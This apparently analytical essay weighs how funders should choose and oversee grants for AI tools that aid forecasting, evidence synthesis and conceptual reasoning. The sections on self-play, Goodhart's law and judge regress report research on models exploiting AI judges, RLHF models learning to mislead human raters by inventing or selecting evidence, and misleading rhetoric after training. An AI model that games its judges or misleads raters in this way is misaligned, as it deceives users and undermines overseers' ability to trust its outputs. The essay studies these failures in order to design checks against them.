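- **More than a year ahead:** There are no results to train on in time, so people have to judge the reasoning. The medium-range experiments tell them what to look for.

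For example, researchers could have one group of systems argue from historical analogies and another start from how often similar events have happened. If the analogies led to poor predictions across hundreds of six-month forecasts, raters could give arguments from analogy lower scores in a forecast for 2040. This lesson would be much more useful than learning that some incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt gives good results, because people can understand it and consider whether it still applies.

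Finnveden also wants experiments in which an AI system tries to mislead people as subtly as it can. If it succeeds on questions about the next six months, where researchers can measure the damage, people have little reason to trust their own judgement on longer-range questions.

The proposal depends on the same kinds of argument working over both short and long periods, and they may not. Methods that assume continuity will do well over six months, because most things stay roughly as they are, but methods that detect slow changes might be better over twenty years. Past-casting could test this over five years, but not over twenty unless someone can train a competent model on much older text.

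### Self-play

Self-play worked for AlphaGo because the rules of Go decide who wins. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden ask whether it could also teach a model to reason well without a supply of correct answers. They think such a training loop is worth looking for in advance, because models may be able to benefit from it before they can invent it themselves.

The obvious candidate is debate, in which two copies of a model argue, a judge picks the winner, and training strengthens whatever the winner did. This gives each copy an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, this training has made judges more accurate and in one case improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training with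 an AI judge.

Unlike a game of Go, a debate has no rules that settle who was right. Debate training leads towards the truth only if true claims are easier to defend to the judge than false ones. Carro and colleagues found that when similar AI judges deliberated as a group, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The effect reversed in more diverse groups, so a grant for debate training should probably pay for varied judges.

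### When approval becomes the target

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem for AI judges as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random and tends to average out, but training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias. Suppose quality and bias are independent and normally distributed across a model's answers, and bias has three times the variance. Answers that score 4 points above average will then, on average, be 1 point higher in quality and 3 points higher in bias. If quality stops improving, any further gains in the score come from bias. Quality can also fall if the bias favours something harmful, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues' model filled its answers with extra claims.

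In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to provide a clear demonstration with people. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with scores from a reward model. People with three minutes per question approved more of the model's answers after training, although its accuracy had barely changed. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence.

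Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious faults in the set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, by an AI model's estimate. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. They fixed this in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

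The researchers didn't repeat the human study or test the other versions, and they still think rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full text made a great difference. A funder can sometimes supply what was missing, for example by giving raters the original studies and enough time to read them. But no additional text would let raters determine whether a distinction between two meanings of "conscious" is the right one.

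*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a test about shopping advice. A good reputation may also make people less careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. If a tool does well on questions people can check, they might also trust it on questions they can't.

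### Epistemic misalignment and the regress of judges

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term epistemic misalignment for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. The lack of ground truth only delays progress if developers can't measure quality and therefore can't build a strong tool. It becomes dangerous when their methods are good enough to build a powerful tool that optimizes for the wrong thing. For example, society might give enormous resources to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are, because of a persuasive system whose philosophy was wrong.

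Using AI judges to check judgment and synthesis leads to a regress. Someone has to check the first judge, and if another AI system does it, someone has to check that system too. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden ask how to ensure that small errors shrink as this continues, but don't have an answer.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, would produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best group of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases where a different kind of AI judge had confidently disagreed with the label treated as correct. A panel of three language models gave the same answer as that judge in 82 of them. Some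 of the labels may have been wrong, but the result gives little reason to think the panel was an independent check.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in more detail that such errors could survive careful review. They consider using AI systems to research the safety of their successors, and assume the systems aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. They call some of the tasks hard-to-supervise and fuzzy, meaning that the tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is consistently flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can do it without being able to define a bus. Judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is harder to supervise.

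Combining evidence is another of these tasks. Suppose ten AI-written papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Each paper could be correct given its stated uncertainty, while the overall conclusion could still be far too confident, as in report A on school breakfasts. AI systems make this more likely because copies of one model share their training and can produce more papers than anyone has time to compare. Their mistakes may also differ from human ones, so reviewers won't know where to look.

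Human science has the same weaknesses but usually recovers. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't count on such a recovery, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

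They see two ways to train AI systems for such work, and neither is ready. Developers could train on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers to harder ones, but they can't confirm that it does without a way to evaluate the harder tasks. Or they could use scalable oversight to divide a hard task into easier pieces. Some pieces will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

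This argument is weaker for most epistemic AI. For example, a ministry that gets a poor report on school breakfasts can try the policy in a few districts and change its mind. The argument is strongest for irreversible decisions and for philosophical questions where no later event will reveal a mistake. Finished research and past-cast questions provide some evidence about transfer, but only for tasks that resemble them.

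### When companies adopt the check

A good public check can make a neglected problem less neglected. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial-style research system whose developers already test it on ResearchRubrics, which others built and released. If a $280,000 rubric leads several companies to spend millions of their own money on better synthesis, it may achieve far more than a tool funded by the same grant. The companies' investment would then be a sign that the grant had succeeded, and the funder could move on.

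But companies will improve what the check measures. With the rubric for school breakfasts, a developer could raise report B's score from 11 to 20 by fixing a sample size and adding a study, but would have no reason to fix report A. Reports would become more complete and better sourced, which would be of some use. Companies would still neglect the weighing of evidence as much as before, and customers would find this harder to notice because every report would look careful.

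A funder can reduce this risk by paying for a second, slower check that developers don't train on, such as syntheses of old studies on questions that a later trial has settled. If scores rise on the public rubric but not on the second check, companies are probably optimising the proxy. Small organisations can do this work. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that those with good incentives but little money should concentrate on public evaluations, which cost less than building the tools and could give larger developers a reason to build better ones.

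## Comparing projects that differ in both respects

A check is valuable only if it changes what people build or use. In the earlier comparison, the conceptual research tool was worth 2.7b and the forecasting tool 1.6b, where b is the benefit of having either tool a month earlier. In that comparison, a failed project was worth zero. If people might adopt a misleading conceptual tool, the ranking can reverse, and a funder can then estimate how much a check is worth.

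### What a check is worth

Suppose the conceptual tool has a 15% chance of working, as before, and a 30% chance of misleading people who adopt it anyway. In the remaining 55% of cases it has no effect. If a misleading tool does 6b of harm, the grant is worth

0.15 × 18 × b − 0.30 × 6b = 2.7b − 1.8b = 0.9b

The forecasting tool is now the better choice, assuming its public record would expose it if it were misleading. But suppose a panel of experts tests the conceptual tool before release and cuts the chance of a misleading tool reaching users to 10%. The conceptual tool's value rises to 2.7b − 0.6b = 2.1b, so the check adds 1.2b.

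A funder who can afford only one of the tools gains only 0.5b from the check, because without it the funder would have chosen the forecasting tool and got 1.6b. The check is worth the full 1.2b if someone else is going to build the conceptual tool anyway, which is a good reason to test tools that companies have already decided to release.

The check also costs money. The conceptual tool and its check do more good per dollar than the forecasting tool only if together they cost less than about 1.31 times as much (2.1 / 1.6). If each tool costs $1 million, the funder can spend up to about $310,000 on the check, slightly more than the estimated cost of the human-written criteria in ResearchRubrics.

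Mistakes by the panel can easily erase the advantage. If it wrongly rejects a fifth of the good tools, the benefit falls from 2.7b to 2.16b and the total to 1.56b, just below the forecasting tool's. A panel that approves nearly everything could be worse than none. If its approval persuaded more people to trust bad tools and so raised the chance of harm to 40%, the conceptual tool would be worth only 0.3b.

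The next table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Conceptual tool without check | Conceptual tool with check | Forecasting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9b | 2.1b | 1.6b |
| Conceptual tool has a 10% chance of working | 0 | 1.2b | 1.6b |
| Conceptual tool has a 20% chance of working | 1.8b | 3.0b | 1.6b |
| Better models limit its lead to 10 months | −0.3b | 0.9b | 1.6b |
| Crowding out halves the forecasting tool's gain | 0.9b | 2.1b | 0.8b |
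| A misleading tool does 2b of harm | 2.1b | 2.5b | 1.6b |
| A misleading tool does 12b of harm | −0.9b | 1.5b | 1.6b |
| A misleading tool does 20b of harm | −3.3b | 0.7b | 1.6b |

The amount of harm affects the value of the unchecked tool most. Changing the harm from 2b to 20b changes that value by 5.4b, while doubling the chance of success from 10% to 20% changes it by 1.8b. These ranges are invented, but the range for harm should be wide, because a wrong distinction between two meanings of "conscious" might waste an afternoon or might shape how a country treats AI systems for decades.

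If the other numbers stay the same, the check changes the ranking only when a misleading tool does between about 3.7b and 11b of harm. The conceptual tool ranks higher below that range even without a check, and the forecasting tool ranks higher above it even with one. A funder should therefore ask how bad the worst likely mistake would be, and whether anyone could reverse it, before spending much time estimating the chance of success.

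### Starting with checkable work

Some funders may prefer to start with checkable work, because they quickly learn which teams and methods are good and the successes build a public record. Finnveden made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay for Forethought. He argued that demonstrations of AI forecasting could persuade AI companies and governments to invest in epistemic tools, and would have served that purpose even if the methods became obsolete or a larger company overtook the team.

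Finnveden was only somewhat convinced, because people might ignore such demonstrations and rely on their general impression of how clever the models are. The argument is weaker now than in 2024, because AI systems already forecast about as well as the best people and several companies sell their forecasts. One more demonstration would probably change few minds. Learning can also be slow. In the earlier example, telling two forecasting tools apart on live questions took about 22 months.

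A more serious objection is that accurate forecasts may not help anyone. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold estimates that the effective altruism movement has given nearly $100 million to forecasting. Work on other causes has freed hens from cages and saved people from malaria. The critic sees no comparable list of decisions that forecasting improved, and thinks funders continue partly because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

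In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who has a stake in the question, replies that much of the institute's influence is confidential, including its work with AI companies on when to add safeguards. One public example is a tournament in which forecasters predicted that most AI benchmarks would soon be too easy. That prediction helped inspire Coefficient Giving's call for better benchmarks. The chief executive thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure.

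A commenter replied that superforecasters in the same tournament had given AI only a 1% chance of causing human extinction. If that number was far too low, advice based on it could have made the companies' policies worse. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies was mostly about AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

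Brier scores can't settle this dispute, because the effect of a forecast on a company's safety policy is about as hard to verify as the quality of strategic advice. A funder who starts with forecasting will quickly learn whether the tool is accurate, but finding out whether the grant did any good will take longer and may not be possible.

The critic also says the market would have paid for forecasting platforms anyway, and notes that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. This is a good argument against funding another platform but a much weaker one against paying for particular forecasts, because the critic also complains that markets are full of bets on basketball players and the next five minutes of the bitcoin price. The chief executive adds that markets give people little reason to forecast unlikely events or to share their reasoning.

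### Letting experiments come first

Another approach is to fund experimental research and use it to make conceptual work easier later. Carlsmith makes the best case for this, although he writes about AI safety research and says he isn't arguing for a particular balance between experimental and conceptual work. He expects AI to automate experimental research sooner because its results are easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual research.

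He suggests several such experiments. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with AI help. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. To study how skills carry over to harder tasks, they could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Success would be some evidence about how the model performs on problems of difficulty 3, which nobody can grade.

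Such experiments take time, and the conceptual tool loses some of its lead while the funder waits. Suppose six months of experiments raise its chance of working from 15% to 25% and cut the chance of a misleading tool from 30% to 10%. The lead falls from 18 months to 12, and the tool is worth

0.25 × 12 × b − 0.10 × 6b = 2.4b

compared with 0.9b if the funder had started immediately. If the experiments take twelve months, the lead is only six months and the value is 0.9b again. Anything slower than that makes waiting for the experiments a mistake.

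The main objection is that companies may pay for much of this research themselves. Carlsmith expects strong commercial incentives to solve evaluation problems, because the same problems limit AI's usefulness for designing products or developing business strategies. He also worries that the solutions could come too late, or depend on much more powerful and dangerous systems. Good results at difficulties 1 and 2 may also be weak evidence about work that differs in kind, as Bowkis and colleagues argue about AI safety research.

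The planted-mistake experiment stands up to these objections better than most. It uses conceptual arguments directly, and few companies need it for a product.

### Work that should last

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes a test that would exclude much of the field. Under this test, a project is "durable" if more computing power won't solve the problem by default and industry has no incentive to put huge effort into it. The first condition comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that make good use of computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise.

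A forecasting system that follows a fixed series of hand-written steps fails the first condition, because a better model will probably choose its own steps. Making AI agents better at long tasks fails the second, because companies already compete to do it. Finnveden thought that experiments to find which arguments help people reach the truth met both conditions, as did automatic generation of forecasting questions.

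In the example, durability protects the months gained but doesn't affect the chance of success or the harm from a misleading tool. The conceptual tool passes the test easily, but without a check it is still worth less than the forecasting tool.

Funders should apply the test again before renewing a grant, because a project can stop passing it. Automatic question generation was a good candidate in 2024, but forecasting companies now train models on resolved questions, so they have their own reason to produce more. A free public supply of questions may still need a grant.

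In the April essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden advise collecting expert judgements now. This advice is compatible with the test, and with preferring computing power to human knowledge, if developers use the judgements to train or evaluate each new model rather than write the experts' methods into the software of one tool. Even work that soon becomes obsolete has some value because, as Finnveden says, the people who did it may be able to improve later models faster.

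### Waiting for cheaper tools

If AI systems will soon do most of the research and programming, a foundation could save its money and build the same tools later for much less. Suppose the conceptual tool costs $1 million today and will cost $100,000 in a year. Leaving out the risk of harm, the grant is worth 2.7b today. In a year, the possible lead will have fallen from 18 months to 6, so the grant will be worth 0.9b. But the same $1 million could then fund ten such projects, worth 9b in total.

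This calculation is weak because development becomes cheaper for everyone. If someone else would finish only a month after the grantee, each grant is worth 0.15b and the ten together 1.5b, less than the single grant today. With these numbers, waiting is better only if each later grant brings its project forward by more than 1.8 months. The funder also has to find ten equally good projects, which may be difficult in such a small field.

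In the April essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect automation to make strong tools quick to build for anyone who can pay for enough computing power. But they argue against waiting until the tools cost almost nothing, because the computing power may remain expensive and the order in which tools arrive could matter.

They also describe a danger they call trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain more trust, so an early tool may be hard to displace even after something better appears. The early tool could come from a group that wants to manipulate its users. More likely, it would be mediocre, and its seller would have a commercial reason to praise it and disparage its rivals.

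It therefore makes sense to postpone a large software project that a future model could complete in a week, but not the slower human work of collecting expert judgements or gaining a ministry's trust.

### Paying for use instead of development

For some tools, the main problem is that nobody uses them. 80,000 Hours suggests work such as fitting tools into how important institutions already make decisions, teaching people to use the tools, and solving privacy problems that prevent adoption. In the *Comment* on forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive reports that decision-makers especially want to add confidential documents to a forecast. They also rely on experts they can cite in a government report, and most forecasting platforms don't have forecasts from such experts.

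In the 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden suggested that developers should improve their tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, because governments would be harder to work with. He held this view weakly, and it applies less to forecasting now that the tools are good. He also wanted people inside AI companies to use epistemic tools early, because they will make important decisions and have access to the best models.

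Tools for tracking misinformation may need early adoption more than most. According to the April Forethought essay, building them currently takes editorial judgement and specialist knowledge, which responsible groups are more likely to have. Once AI can do most of this work, anyone with enough computing power could build a convincing tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want systems that outsiders can inspect, so that people can tell which ones are trustworthy.

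Adoption multiplies a tool's value, even when that value is negative. If a misleading conceptual tool does 12b of harm, a conceptual tool that nobody checks is worth −0.9b, and a campaign that doubled its users would double that loss. An adoption grant is therefore a good choice for forecasting tools with a public record, such as the forecasts for public health agencies in the earlier example, but a poor one for conceptual tools that nobody has tested.

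### What funders have paid for

Funders have tried most of these approaches, usually on a small scale. At the end of the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship, participants could present their plans and prototypes to potential funders, and in some cases the foundation was willing to keep supporting them or help start an organisation. A fellowship like this is a cheap way to try ideas whose value nobody can yet measure.

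In the same year, the funding platform Manifund and the research-tool company Elicit held a hackathon on AI for epistemics. About 40 people took part, and three of the nine projects judged won shares of a $10,000 prize pool. One project looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper, and its developers tested it on 100 papers. Another tried to find the points underlying two newspaper columnists' disagreements. In the opening speeches, the organisers said the key challenge was telling whether a tool improved people's thinking or was just fun to use.

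Open Philanthropy, before it became Coefficient Giving, made larger grants. Mantic received $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance (Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research*). FutureSearch received $356,000 in May 2025 to automate forecasting questions, with free public results, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*. The Forecasting Research Institute received $100,000 for a forecasting benchmark (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*) and $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts who forecast AI progress (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

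Grants for harder-to-check work have been smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced $50,000 for David Rozado, a professor who studies political bias in language models. Among other things, he tests whether a model judges the methods of different studies consistently. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, $100,000 to try out AI systems that help groups solve complex problems.

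The six grants fall roughly into these categories:

| Project | Amount | Ease of checking | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic's forecasting models | $610,000 | High | High, except for the work on governance |
| FutureSearch's question generation | $356,000 | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Forecasting benchmark | $100,000 | High | Low |
| Expert panel on AI progress | $1,071,000 | High, though some answers take years | Low |
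| Rozado's bias research | $50,000 | Mixed: consistency is measurable, fairness is disputed | Low to moderate |
| Brookings's group problem-solving | $100,000 | Low | Uncertain |

About 93% of the $2.3 million went to forecasting. But only 27% went to Mantic, the one project with clear commercial interest, and two thirds went to checkable work that few customers would pay for. If that pattern were typical, funders would be favoring projects whose progress can be measured, but most of their money would go to work that companies wouldn't have done anyway.

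The sorting is too rough to establish this. It relies on short grant announcements, and moving FutureSearch into the commercial group would raise that group's share from 27% to 42%. The grants also come from different years and are a small part of what these funders support. Four of the six came from one foundation that had a forecasting programme, so forecasting's large share is not surprising.

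Some projects don't fit the pattern. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* reports that early prototypes in the programme it runs with FIRE included writing tools that preserve the user's own voice. It is hard to measure whether such a tool improves anyone's thinking, but companies have good reason to build it because customers will like it.

### How funders choose

In its call for proposals on forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving said it would judge projects mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could affect high-stakes decisions if they did. It favoured applicants with evidence that similar projects had worked before, experience with high-stakes decision-makers, or signs that those decision-makers wanted the product. Applicants also had to explain how their approach differed from what others in the field were doing.

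Past success is easier to demonstrate in forecasting than in conceptual research. A reviewer who scores the chance of success separately will naturally prefer a tool with an 80% chance to one with a 15% chance, even though the second was worth more in the original example. Multiplying the chance of success by the expected benefit avoids this bias, but only if the reviewer is willing to put a number on the benefit.

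The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, includes neglectedness in its *Assessment Criteria* by asking how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its grant. Proposals with significant commercial potential tend to score lower on this question. The foundation also assesses impact, feasibility, risk and cost-effectiveness. Neither foundation lists a separate criterion for how anyone would find out that a finished tool was misleading, although the example suggests that this can decide which project to fund.

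The applications a funder receives provide some evidence of how neglected an area is. In Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, fact-checking and tools for building consensus were among the areas with especially many applicants. Companies may have little interest in these tools, but many nonprofits and civic groups evidently want to build them. The top-scoring applications focused on a specific community and problem, so some work within the crowded areas may still be neglected.

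Competing funding could increase soon. EA Funds, which makes grants for the effective altruism movement, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting along with its main work on AI safety and governance. It plans to make early, fast grants and to tolerate failures, because it expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and wants more organisations ready to use it. If that money arrives, a grant for work it would have funded anyway will bring that work forward by less time. Training people and starting organisations would become more valuable, because later funders can support experienced teams only if those teams already exist.

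## Running a grant whose results are hard to measure

A funder that chooses a hard-to-verify project still has to notice if the work is going badly. If it sets numerical targets, such as a benchmark score, and pays or renews the grant accordingly, Goodhart's law applies: grantees can end up pursuing the target at the expense of the project's goal. For example, a project to improve how AI weighs conflicting studies could turn into one that tidies the AI's citations.

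### When strong incentives backfire

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when rewarding measurable work does harm. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drill basic skills and stop teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

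Applied to a grant, the model works like this:

1. A grantee divides its effort between a task the funder can measure and one it can't.
2. The funder pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance.
3. The grantee does some unmeasured work even without a bonus, because people enjoy their work up to a point.
4. A bonus increases effort on the measured task. If both tasks compete for the same hours, effort on the unmeasured task falls.
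5. The funder sets the bonus by weighing the gain against the loss.

If the measurements are exact, their formula reduces to

best bonus per measured hour = value of a measured hour − (unmeasured hours displaced × value of an unmeasured hour)

Suppose an hour of checking citations is worth $100 to the funder, and an hour spent working out how much weight each study deserves is worth $150:

| Effect of an extra hour on citations | Calculation | Best bonus |
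|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 hours of weighing | 100 + 0.2 × 150 | $130 |
| Doesn't affect weighing | 100 − 0 | $100 |
| Displaces 0.5 hours of weighing | 100 − 0.5 × 150 | $25 |
| Displaces 0.8 hours of weighing | 100 − 0.8 × 150 = −20 | None |

If the measurements are noisy and the grantee dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

In an extreme case, any bonus is a mistake. Suppose a team will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed grant and doesn't mind how it splits that time between two tasks, one of which earns citations. The week's value is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. Without a bonus, the team can split its time evenly, as the funder wants, and produce 20 × 20 = 400. With even a small bonus for citations, it spends every hour on that task and produces 40 × 0 = 0.

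Fixed pay works here only because the team is willing to do good work anyway. A team that had lost interest would receive the same money, so the funder still needs a way to notice. Even when a grant pays a fixed sum for two years, the prospect of renewal can act as a bonus. If the grantee knows that renewal depends on a benchmark, it has a strong incentive to raise that score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and offering strong incentives only to the people with measurable tasks. A funder could pay one contractor for each citation error its software finds and give another team a fixed grant to study how to weigh evidence. They also find that an employer should restrict outside work most when performance is hard to measure. A grantee with a fixed grant and a profitable consulting business may gradually give its most productive hours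 to the business.

### Scientists with time to fail

Evidence from biology suggests that patient funding can produce better research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit that typically appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. HHMI scientists can drop a failing idea and start another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for specified projects, often for three years, and is less forgiving of failure.

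The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Its comparison group began with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. Azoulay and his co-authors excluded people without a reasonable match, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

HHMI appointment is estimated to have increased a scientist's publications by 39% and their papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that ranked lower in citations than any of their earlier work. One would expect more top papers and more poorly cited ones if the scientists were taking more risks.

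The two groups performed about equally for three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. An evaluation of the programme after two years would have found no benefit.

HHMI still held its scientists to account. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Recent achievements helped predict who passed the second review, but not the first. Scientists submitted only their five best papers from the period, so having many minor papers did not help.

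HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its selection panels may have recognised people who were about to do something original anyway. The statistical adjustments can account for past publications but not for plans the scientists hadn't written down. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Since HHMI offered freedom, time, money and detailed feedback together, the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

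A longer grant may do little by itself to change research strategy. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Changes of 15–30% in either shifted the chance of choosing a particular research strategy by only 1–2 percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Staff at a small AI nonprofit have even less job security, so extending their grant from 24 months to 30 probably won't make them take more risks. These were survey answers, though, and HHMI differed from NIH by much more than a few extra months.

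Ordinary renewal decisions seem to discourage risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles using four measures of risk. NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. Some of this penalty may be sensible, because risky projects can be bad ones. But among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier work more often, which suggests that reviewers were too cautious.

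### How much expert reviewers can predict

Without a good measure of results, most funders ask experts. Whether experts can predict which research will succeed depends on how similar the projects are. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 in which better review scores went with better results. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

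*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with the best scores, since NIH now rejects most of the others. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, picking by score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

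The two results are compatible. Reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they are bad at ranking the strong ones. Both analyses cover only funded projects, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have done.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) got around this limitation by studying 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. Many were later published elsewhere, so Wang could count citations for about 70% of them. The rejected papers with the highest average review scores ranked 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection, depending on how many Wang picked. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than random ones. This is evidence against the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal the others dislike. But Wang measured average citations, which may not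 capture the rare breakthroughs that supporters of golden tickets hope for.

This evidence supports averaging several experts' opinions in a progress review and ignoring small differences in their scores. It is less informative about whether experts can recognise good conceptual work, since a misleading distinction between two meanings of "conscious" could still be widely cited.

### Practical checks and what they cost

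The next table shows estimated costs for a two-year, $1 million grant to build an AI tool that synthesises evidence for government ministries. The estimates use an assumed rate of $100 an hour for experts and test users.

| Practice | Error it catches | Cash cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with stopping rules | Continuing to pay for a failed project | Little beyond the reviews | Can stop good work that is slow |
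| Blind comparison with a general model | Paying for a tool that is no better than existing ones | $39,000 for two rounds | Experts may prefer the wrong answer |
| Outside experts | Funders making excuses for their own choices | $16,000 for two reviews | Experts know less about the project |
| Decision tests | Tools that please users without helping them | $38,000 | Needs cases with known answers |
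| Review a year later | Early praise that doesn't last | $10,000 | Too late to change the grant |
| Prizes | Paying for promises | The prize money | Entrants bear the risk |
| Advance predictions | Paying for what companies would have shipped | $2,000 | Can't prove what would have happened |

#### Stages and stopping rules

Suppose a grant pays $300,000 for the first stage and $700,000 for the second, and the project has a 15% chance of working. A review between the stages stops 60% of the projects that would have failed, but also 20% of those that would have worked. The chance of success drops to 12%, and expected spending drops to $622,000. Each million dollars then produces 0.19 successes on average, compared with 0.15 without the review.

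With these numbers, a funder whose review mistakenly stops more than about 40% of the good projects would do better to pay the full grant at the start.

The HHMI results suggest that disappointing early output is a bad reason to stop. A better stopping rule names an event that would make success implausible. For example, the funder could stop if no ministry has agreed to try the tool after nine months, or if experts clearly prefer a general-purpose model's reports. Writing the rules in advance makes it harder for the funder to excuse a favourite project or to drop a grantee out of impatience.

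ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, gives its staff more discretion. They can abandon a project or change its budget and timeline (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020, *Know when to fold 'em*). This helps when something happens that no rule covers, but it relies on the staff's judgement, which is hard to test when a project's results are hard to verify.

HHMI kept paying scientists for two years after ending their appointments. An epistemic AI funder could similarly promise a few months' salary after ending a grant, so that a team doesn't immediately lose its income by admitting its idea has failed.

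Payment by milestone is stricter, because a company gets the money only after it reaches an agreed goal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, recommends it for commercial demonstration of technology rather than for research and development. In the example, milestones would suit the tool's document search but not its weighing of evidence.

#### Blind comparisons and outside experts

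In a blind comparison, the grantee's tool and the best available general model each write a report answering the same questions from the same documents. Experts then choose the better report without knowing which system wrote it. Someone other than the grantee should write the general model's instructions, because the grantee has little reason to help a rival perform well. Both reports should have the same format and length limit, or the experts may recognise the tool or reward the longer report.

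If the experts prefer the grantee's tool 60% of the time, a funder needs about

7.84 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 196

comparisons to distinguish this from an even split, by the standards used earlier for forecasts. The table allows an hour for each. The second round should use new questions and the newest general model.

It is safest to use the result only to decide whether the grantee passes. If a higher score brought more money, the grantee would have reason to keep improving what experts notice in an hour, as happens when developers train on rubrics or AI judges. With a fixed pass mark, a grantee that has passed can go back to improving what experts don't notice.

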